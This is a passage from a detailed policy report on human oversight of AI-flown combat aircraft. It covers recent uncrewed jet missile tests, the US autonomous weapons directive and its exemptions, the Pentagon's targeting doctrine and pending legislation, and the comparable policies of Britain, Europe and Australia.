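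The Australian test has the clearest chain of command. According to Boeing, the MQ-28 took off separately from a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a converted airliner with a large radar and operators at consoles. An operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. The fighter, which was closer to the MQ-28 than the E-7A was, tracked the target with its sensors, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A to fire, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile.

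Turkey's Kizilelma shot down a target over the Black Sea with a radar-guided missile. Baykar, its manufacturer, publicised the radar, the missile and the hit, but has apparently not said who gave permission to fire or how the order reached the jet. The aircraft normally has a crew at a ground station, so the order probably came from there.

The YFQ-44A's operator was unlikely to be in a fighter cockpit in July, though this is an inference. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA designs during the summer without controlling them, and that an F-22 pilot first controlled a CCA in flight in October.

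The YFQ-42A fired its missile from the range at China Lake in California, according to GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft division of General Atomics. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force release saying that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked that the jet carried out operator commands precisely. The check matters because human control over a weapon depends on the jet carrying out orders correctly.

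Both American shots were easier than the other two in one respect, because their digital targets existed only as data and nobody had to find an aircraft in the sky and identify whose it was. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, stressed that the missile fired in July "was tracking the target", which is evidence about the missile and its data links. None of the four tests, including the two with real target drones, seems to have required anyone to tell an enemy from a friend or a bystander.

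### Directing a jet from an F-22

In the first of the recent cockpit demonstrations, on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Each aircraft carried an L3Harris software-defined radio, and the tablet worked through a computing module that lets engineers add new software to the F-22 (GA-ASI, 2025). The companies paid for the flight themselves. McDonald reports in *GA-ASI, Lockheed Martin, and L3Harris team for crewed-uncrewed connectivity flight test* that they also tested the connection with a ground station.

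Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the test, called such cockpit interfaces "simple and intuitive". But Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with a tablet, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a second aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, said in 2024 that a touch screen might be the fastest way to begin experiments but not the final answer. Atwood's remark deserves more weight than Lockheed's press release because General Atomics had been developing tablet controls itself.

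The February 2026 test again paired an F-22 with an MQ-20, this time with the government's reference autonomy software on the fighter, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A, in flight. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback", after the player who calls the plays in American football. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the drone manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software. The Air Force also published nothing about how much of the pilot's attention the drone took up, which is the main doubt about having pilots direct drones while flying.

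In each of these demonstrations, the pilot directed one uncrewed jet.

### Cockpit, command aircraft or ground

A ground team depends on a long data link, but unlike a fighter pilot, it can load the plan, launch the jet and get it ready to fly again. Its members have no aircraft of their own to fly and can share the work or take shifts.

A fighter cockpit is probably the best place from which to change a plan during a fight, because it has a shorter link and a closer view, but a supervisor there also has the least attention to spare. The F-22 has only one seat, so no second crew member can take over the drones.

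An operator on an E-7A sits at a console, sees a radar picture of a large area, and has colleagues nearby who can check a contact or take over another task. But the E-7A is a converted airliner that has to stay well back from enemy missiles, so the operator's link to the uncrewed jets is fairly long. An air force has few of these aircraft, and losing one could leave several uncrewed jets without a supervisor.

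The Australian test suggests that air forces will not have to choose a single place from which to command uncrewed aircraft. The crew of an E-7A took control of the MQ-28 after take-off, and a fighter crew could do the same. At each handover, each person might believe the other is in charge, so the MQ-28 would need to accept weapon orders from only one of them at a time.

A jet's autonomy may also vary during a flight. In Aerospace America, Lee and co-authors describe "scalable autonomy", in which a pilot could raise or lower a drone's independence depending on how much the mission commander trusts it. Pilots would be tempted to raise it when they are busy, and they are busiest when the fighting is most intense. If scalable autonomy applied to weapons as well as flying, human control would be weakest when mistakes are most likely to kill someone.

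### From prototypes to a fleet

No CCA is in regular combat service yet. The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026. It was confident it would buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and had a long-term goal of about 1,000, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Stassis reports that by October it was also aiming for 500 combat-ready jets by 2032.

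A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in the spring of 2026, and the type did not fly for about a month. In September, General Atomics delivered a YFQ-42A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for further evaluation. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that both types are due to take part in Emerald Flag, a military exercise, in December 2026.

Factories are already building CCAs, but the Air Force has not yet chosen a main supplier for their software. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name the supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. Until it chooses, nobody can say exactly which orders a CCA will accept or how it will report back.

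### How many jets per person?

The Air Force does not appear to have published how many CCAs one person is meant to direct. The closest figure is a purchasing ratio. ЦАМТО's *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, a Russian trade report, says that the goal of about 1,000 CCAs assumes two for each crewed F-47 and F-35A. The F-47 is still in development.

The ratio of two CCAs per fighter was made for sizing a fleet, though it is a reasonable first guess at how many a pilot would command. Some CCAs would be under repair at any time, and a ground team or command aircraft might direct others. The ratio could also differ in the early years. The Air Force has roughly 180 F-22s, so 500 CCAs would come to nearly three per F-22. That number would fall if other fighters also controlled CCAs, which the service is considering.

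In experiments, one person has commanded more than two drones. DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed in the 2010s to let one person command a group of them. In tests in Arizona that DARPA announced in 2018, a human commander gave objectives to as many as six real drones and 24 simulated ones. The drones divided up the work, searched for targets and reacted to simulated air defences. When the testers cut communications, the drones kept following the commander's plan without live direction.

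In CODE, the commander directed the group and its goals rather than each drone, and the drones decided among themselves which would do what. This takes much less of the commander's attention, but it also means the commander may not know why a particular drone is heading for a particular target.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI that coordinates far larger groups in simulation, with teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision. Learned models propose actions, and a separate set of rules checks the consequential ones against hard limits. A person sets the goals, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

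The bottleneck in that design is the supervisor's time, because adding aircraft makes little extra work for the software, but a person must review each attack that needs approval. If 200 jets each found a target in the same minute, one supervisor would have less than a third of a second for each. The useful measure is therefore how many attacks a person can judge properly in a given time, which may be quite small however many jets are in the air.

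### When software directs the pilots

Software has also acted as the supervisor. An air battle manager normally watches a radar picture from the ground or from an aircraft like the E-7A and tells fighter pilots where to go and which contacts to deal with. In August 2025 Fox News reported a test in which US Air Force and Navy pilots consulted an AI "air battle manager" made by the company Raft. The software helped them confirm that they were flying as planned and gave them directions when they had to change course.

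The pilots were still flying their own aircraft, so presumably any of them could overrule the software by ignoring it, though this might be hard in practice. Pilots follow a battle manager because the battle manager can see things they can't, and they would have the same reason to follow software with a wider radar picture. A pilot might spot that an instruction would lead to a collision, but would have little basis for rejecting one that sent the flight after the wrong contact.

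The Air Force has also tried AI as a planning aid for the people who run a battle. SETA's article cites a finding that such tools drew up plans about 400 times faster than humans, and quotes a US general who said a human would still have to make sure the plans were viable. This check lets staff reject a plan before it reaches a pilot, but they keep most of the speed advantage only if checking a plan takes much less time than writing one.

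## What does US policy require of the humans in charge?

The US Air Force lets only a human operator decide to release a weapon from a CCA. This is stricter than the policy for the US military as a whole, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires the military to design weapons so that people can exercise judgment over them, to test them realistically, and to get senior approval for most of the autonomous ones. It does not ban autonomous weapon systems or require a human in the loop, a phrase that does not appear in it. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, said that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

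The department first issued the directive in 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War, though its legal name has not changed.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive covers weapons and armed aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, but not unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. An AI agent that flies the X-62A with only simulated missiles therefore seems to fall outside it. The directive does not require a pilot aboard an AI-flown aircraft, or anyone who can take over the flying.

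For aircraft that carry weapons, the main distinction is who selects the target. A weapon that can select targets itself once activated is an autonomous weapon system. If an operator selects the target, it is a semi-autonomous weapon system, though its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the missile. The F-35's AI target suggestions would count as semi-autonomous, as long as the pilot picks what to attack.

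The definition sets no standard for how well the operator chooses. A pilot who studies a contact for five minutes and one who accepts the software's suggestion after two seconds have both selected a target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous in both cases, even though the pilots exercise very different amounts of control.

Another gap is that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so headquarters software that picks targets for many aircraft might not be covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but thinks the existing definitions need only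 an update.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. But the wording does show that the judgment concerns the use of force, which is broader than each shot. A pilot who tells a jet to fire at any aircraft that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes has exercised judgment about where and when to use force, even though the jet will pick each target. The officials who review the weapon have to decide whether that is enough.

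A flexible standard can allow for different situations. When dozens of missiles are attacking a ship, there may not be time for a person to approve each shot at them, but a person probably should approve each shot by a jet hunting near an airliner route. One fixed level of involvement would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the jet. However, it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail a flexible standard. Many governments and campaigners would prefer a legal requirement of meaningful human control.

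The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off the attack or get more input from the operator. A jet therefore may not leave its assigned area to chase a target without more input from the operator, unless the commander meant to allow that.

The directive has no separate rule for a jet that loses its data link, although it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Its definitions partly cover this case. A jet that attacks only the targets an operator picked before the link failed is still semi-autonomous, but one designed to start picking its own targets once the link fails would be autonomous and would usually need senior approval.

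### What operators must know and testers must check

The interface between a weapon and its operator must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly indicating which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

These requirements are sensible, but they omit the details that would matter most to someone supervising a CCA. The directive does not require the display to identify the target the jet has picked, and it sets no minimum time for a supervisor to react. The Air Force has published so little about what its CCAs report back that outsiders can't judge how well the jets would meet even the general requirement.

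Testing must take place in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After the first round of operational testing, testers must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The rule on changes could become a burden for AI-flown aircraft. The X-62A's crews switched between agents on a single flight, and an air force at war would want to retrain its agents whenever the enemy changed tactics. If engineers retrained an agent every week, testers would have only a week to check whether the retraining had introduced new problems.

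The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys. If a confusing display leads a supervisor to approve an attack on the wrong aircraft, that counts as a failure of the weapon system, and the designers can't simply blame the supervisor. However, the directive asks the military only to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it does not give a figure for what is acceptable.

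The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each military service must certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgment over the weapon, and commanders must use it in ways that match its design, testing and approval. The directive does not explain how to divide responsibility among these people after a mistake, which is roughly the problem Kendall said the United States still had to solve.

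### The two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military starts to use them. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

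In the first review, the officials examine a design and plans. They check that the design would allow appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they need test results showing that the weapon, its interface and its operators' training allow that judgment. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and engineers must have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour fast enough.

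The officials approve a type of weapon for a certain kind of use, not each attack. They must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opponents change substantially. The directive does not specify how much retraining of an agent counts as a substantial change.

The second review applies to operational use, which the directive distinguishes from tests, exercises and experiments. A CCA could therefore take part in an exercise such as Emerald Flag without that review.

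### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
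4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which might include some kinds of jamming.

"Supervised" here means an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The last three exemptions cover only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment and not people.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending crewed platforms. A weapon that protects a crewed fighter is exempt only if it is used for local defence against an attack that is time-critical or could overwhelm the defences. The exemption for weapons that protect an uncrewed jet includes neither condition. The directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review contains the same difference, so the difference is probably deliberate.

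The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

The exemption could matter more for CCAs. It clearly applies if a supervised CCA shoots down a missile heading towards it. It is less clear whether it applies if the CCA shoots at the crewed fighter that launched the missile, because the directive does not settle whether equipment with a person inside is a materiel target. The directive also doesn't define how immediate a threat has to be before an attack on it counts as defence. In air combat, almost any enemy fighter within range threatens the jet, so a generous reading of the exemption would let uncrewed jets do a good deal of air-to-air fighting without senior review. There is no public sign that the department reads it this way, but the text does not clearly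 rule it out.

A CCA could also defend the crewed fighter it accompanies. The directive allows this by including "networked defense", in which the weapon does not have to be on the aircraft it protects. The narrower exemption for crewed platforms covers a CCA that intercepts a missile seconds before it would hit the fighter.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, testing, interfaces and legal review. Officials also have to document why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before the military uses it.

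In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries asks. The standard of human judgment, the testing rules and the separate requirement for a legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the department has to report such waivers to Congress.

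### One missile, three cases

If an uncrewed jet on patrol fires an air-to-air missile while an F-22 pilot supervises it, the directive treats the shot differently depending on how the jet got its target.

| The jet fires at | Type of weapon system | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A target the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | None |
| (b) Any target in a group the pilot approved | Semi-autonomous if the group is discrete, such as one formation; autonomous if it is a general class | None for a discrete group; usually both for a class |
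| (c) A target it chose itself while the pilot watched | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Both, unless it is defending something and an exemption applies |

In case (a), the jet can manoeuvre into position by itself and choose when to fire without becoming an autonomous weapon system. The missile can also steer itself after launch. The YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026 seems to have been of this kind.

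Case (b) is harder. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A pilot who tells the jet to attack any of the four fighters in one formation has therefore selected the targets. But the directive doesn't count a type of aircraft as a specific group, so the jet selects the targets if the pilot tells it to attack any fighter of a certain model. The order imagined earlier, to fire at any aircraft that crosses a line within ten minutes, doesn't name a specific group either. A pilot might feel equally in charge giving any of these orders, but only the order about the formation keeps the jet semi-autonomous.

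Even with a discrete group, the jet may have to identify which aircraft are part of the group. If the formation scatters and another aircraft crosses its path, the jet could fire at the wrong one. That would be an unintended engagement, but it would not make the jet an autonomous weapon system, because the definition depends on what the military intends the weapon to attack.

In case (c), the pilot is on the loop, and the power to veto an attack does not make the jet semi-autonomous. If the pilot could not realistically stop an attack in time, the jet would no longer count as operator-supervised and would lose the two defensive exemptions.

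A single jet could offer all three cases as settings. It would then need both reviews, even if its pilots mostly used the first setting, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. With the scalable autonomy that Lee and co-authors describe, if a pilot can raise a jet's independence far enough for it to choose targets, reviewers have to judge the jet by that highest setting.

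If the jet's software could choose targets but the Air Force intended to use it only in the first way, the directive would treat the jet as semi-autonomous. Commanders may not use or modify it to act autonomously without specific approval, unless one of the other exemptions applies. The barrier between (a) and (c) could therefore be an order and a software setting, with no physical difference between the jets.

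### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It outlines a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

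The directive already allows AI to initiate an attack while a human monitors it (case (c)), normally after both senior reviews. The doctrine therefore does not appear to remove a prohibition, but it is still important because it suggests that planners now expect an arrangement that required special approval to become much more common.

The doctrine also recognises serious moral and legal problems in relying on AI. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The revision added material on reducing harm to civilians.

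Critics worry that such arrangements could preserve only the appearance of human control. The supervisor would still have a screen and a veto, and a commander would still be formally responsible. But if the software finds the target, proposes or starts the attack, and supplies the information the supervisor would use to check it, the supervisor may have little reason or time to object.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

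This assurance is stronger than anything in the directive. It may well accurately describe how the department uses AI today, and it does not contradict the doctrine's chapter, which is about the future. But the official did not define "critical", and a commander could be in charge of every decision only in the sense that they sent out the jet that made it. A statement to a journalist is also not binding. If the department means it as a rule, it could put it in the new directive.

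Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, foresees AI determining which targets to hit, but only if humans are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). On this view, people control the weapon mainly by testing it well enough to trust it, and less by approving each attack.

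### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, so even a finished version may not last long.

The memo gives only general instructions for the update's contents. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command. It must also follow the memo's wider policy, which calls for reliable, controllable AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

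These aims could conflict. An official who wanted faster deployment could call the senior reviews an unnecessary barrier, while one who wanted to keep the reviews could call them part of making AI controllable. The memo defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could do both. The memo does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a criticism of America's competitors.

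A week after the memo, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. The letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) asks six questions, including how the new directive will prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. Gallego also raises the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. The friendly-fire question applies directly to CCAs because they are meant to fight close to crewed American jets.

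The department may have finished the update and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. That would be less open than its handling of the 2023 version, which is public. Until the department publishes a new version, the public cannot know whether the senior reviews, the exemptions or the standard of human judgment will change.

The memo also orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth insisted that the department be free to use the models for any purpose it considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using the company's chatbot Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

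### What Congress might add

The department can rewrite its own directive, but it could not rewrite a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 that would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the existing review process into law. According to Liang, the text would also require that:

- human operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or end its operation
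- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- controllers get adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of its target selection data and logic.

These requirements are more specific than the directive's. For instance, a CCA would have to record why it picked a target. This could help investigators after a mistake, but getting useful reasons from a trained agent is a difficult engineering problem. "Manual control" is also hard to interpret for a jet with no stick or throttle for an operator to use.

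The committee did not propose to ban autonomous weapons, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The requirements Liang describes would allow case (c), as long as the pilot could supervise the jet and intervene. The draft does prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered test aircraft and people outside the department could see it, the repository might show how often pilots had to take over during the test flights, which is the largest gap in what is known about them. The department's operational test office would have the added job of checking that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds if Congress approved it.

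The committee based most of this language on a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The House bill would require the department to consider many of the same issues when it updates its policy, but would leave more of the details to the department.

The House passed its version in July, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Senate bill stalled after Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and the conflict with Iran. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reports that congressional staff began to merge the two versions in September and that lawmakers were still negotiating on 28 November. Legal 500 does not list autonomous weapons among the major unresolved disputes, which might mean that the Senate language is safe or that nobody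 would fight hard to keep it. If the bill fails, the next Congress will take it up with Democrats in control of both chambers.

Congress also has to decide on the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to speed up the armed forces' adoption of uncrewed and robotic systems. The department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command needs authorisation in law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the defence bill will provide it.

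## What do other governments require?

Britain, France, Germany, Sweden, Australia, Turkey, China and Russia are all developing, testing or buying combat aircraft that software can fly. None of them appears to have published a general rule that a person must approve every attack. The US Air Force's rule for its CCAs, which reserves that decision for a human operator, is stricter than any of their public standards.

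The standards differ on whether a person must approve each attack, whether someone must be able to intervene during the flight, and whether it can be enough to set limits before takeoff on where, when and what a jet may attack. If such limits are enough, the jet may have no supervisor after takeoff.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has published the most detail. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry gives the example that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

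A British officer in charge of an uncrewed jet might therefore watch the whole patrol, ready to veto an attack, or might only set the area, the hours and the types of target. Either could meet the standard, because the ministry decides case by case how much involvement a weapon needs.

The UK Government told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Setting limits in advance can count as involvement, so a British jet could choose its own targets inside a patrol area without being "fully autonomous" in this sense. Directive 3000.09 would class the same jet as an autonomous weapon system.

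Campaigners quoted in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable, but complained that the policy lacked detail. The ministry has since supplied some. Its internal rules, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), call for "meaningful human control" and treat context-appropriate involvement as the way to achieve it. Several of the rules would affect someone supervising an AI-flown aircraft:

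- Each project must record where people are involved and who is accountable, for every agreed context of use. If the context changes, the project must look at this again. A jet approved for air defence over the sea would need another look before it hunted targets over a city.
- Operators must know the conditions the AI was designed for. There must also be measures to constrain the system, which may include limits on place, time or function.
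- Designers must analyse how people and software divide the work in every mode and at every level of autonomy.

Under the rules, training should also include extreme situations that force people and software to fall back on other ways of working. For a supervisor, that could mean practising what to do when the link fails halfway through an attack.

The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to AI in weapons. If the ethical risk remains severe or critical after safeguards, approval must come from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers. As in the American reviews, they approve a system and its uses, not each attack.

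The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how an AI system reached a particular decision, and relies on testing to measure the system's overall performance. Such testing is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy a jet, but it is less useful to a supervisor in flight. A supervisor who knows that the software identifies aircraft correctly 99 times in 100 cannot tell from that figure whether it has misidentified a particular contact.

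The UK Ministry of Defence's rules may not yet be fully in force. A cover note calls them in many respects an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. By October 2025 every part of the ministry had nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, but the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes this as a starting point.

### Might British weapons choose their own targets?

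In late May 2026, the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that UK ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister at the time, said there must be a human in the loop, but that the military must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required".

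Carns insisted this was consistent with existing policy, and it probably is. The 2022 policy never required a person to choose each target, and Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. Making human involvement optional would be a much bigger change, because it could remove even the duty to set limits in advance.

The government has not announced that change. In the written answer *Armed Forces* (April 2026), defence minister Luke Pollard ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". Pollard used the phrase again in December, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

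The details could still change. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), which record a meeting of its ethics advisers, show that officials were already discussing an update. The stated aim was to strengthen the responsible AI policy while adopting AI ambitiously. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the ministry published in 2026, promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI.

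The same plan sets aside £300 million to start a British CCA programme, with a demonstrator flying by 2030. Under the plan, CCAs would play a key role in air and missile defence during the 2030s. In its 2022 policy, Britain already accepts that a human may be too slow for this kind of task, so it could field jets that fire without individual approval and keep its current standard.

Limits set before take-off also depend on the aircraft being able to follow them. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, under one theory in the Latvian military, the drones had locked onto the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after being jammed. Nobody has confirmed this theory, but a jet that can't determine its position can't reliably stay inside a boundary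 on a map. A supervisor with a working link might notice the mistake.

### France, Germany and Sweden

In a paper submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in July 2022, France, Germany, Sweden and four other European countries proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. Other weapons with autonomous functions would need "appropriate human control".

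This would require more of a supervisor than the British policy does. Commanders would define the mission in advance, including the types of target, and a person would have to approve any substantial change to it. People would also need a communication link and the ability to deactivate the weapon, unless this was technically infeasible. That exception could be broad in air combat, because a government might argue that heavy jamming makes a link infeasible. A supervisor would have the most trouble keeping control on those heavily jammed flights.

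The paper proposed international rules and does not bind the three countries' air forces. The countries' own statements are less specific. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, said France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond any human control. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted that a weapon could make some decisions by itself within a framework set by its commanders. French policy therefore does not seem to rule out a jet that selects targets within limits.

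Germany's 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons removed from human control. The 2021 agreement rejected a narrower category, lethal autonomous weapons *completely* removed from human control. Either wording would allow a jet with a supervisor who could veto its attacks, and the second might also allow a jet whose commander had only set its limits. Both agreements were political programmes of governments that have since left office, and neither contained instructions for operators.

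Sweden does not appear to have published a more specific rule. The pilot kept control of the firing step in the 2025 Gripen trials, but a test procedure is not evidence of what Sweden would require in combat.

France and Germany might have had to agree on something more concrete for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned crewed fighter that would have flown with uncrewed jets. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an expert panel on using new technology responsibly in FCAS, including how to keep humans in control. The panel's advice was not government policy, and the two governments do not appear to have published a joint rule on who would authorise the use of the aircraft's weapons.

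Germany and France dropped their joint fighter in June 2026, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The French manufacturer Dassault wanted to lead its development, while Airbus favoured a more equal partnership, according to 24 Chasa's *Франция и Германия се отказват от съвместния си проект за изтребител*. France also needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on aircraft carriers, but Germany did not.

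A German official said the "combat cloud", the network meant to link aircraft and drones, would continue as a European project, according to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*. European sources told Reuters that work on the uncrewed aircraft might also continue. Much of the oversight problem would then remain, because a French supervisor could be asked to approve an attack on a target that German software had identified from a third country's sensor data. Without the new fighter, pilots of older jets or crews on the ground would presumably have to supervise the uncrewed aircraft.

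### Australia and Turkey

Australia lets officials choose the form of control for each system. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) calls human judgement and accountability "central to lawful, legitimate and responsible use of AI". Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, who must ensure it has an appropriate "control model".

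The department gives a human in the loop, a human on the loop and "machine-machine teaming" as examples of control models, but does not require any particular model for weapons. An Accountable Officer could decide that a person must approve every shot from an MQ-28, or that it is enough for a person to supervise and be able to veto shots. The policy also does not clearly rule out relying on limits set before take-off, though the weapon would still have to pass any required legal review.

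The Accountable Officer would probably not be the person supervising the flight. The department gives capability managers and design authorities as examples, and the post changes hands as a system moves from development into service. The E-7A operator who authorised the MQ-28's test shot, for example, would be accountable for their own contribution, but someone else would have decided how much control they had. The policy requires the Accountable Officer to make sure users have training that matches the risk, and to document a system's limitations before handing it to a successor.

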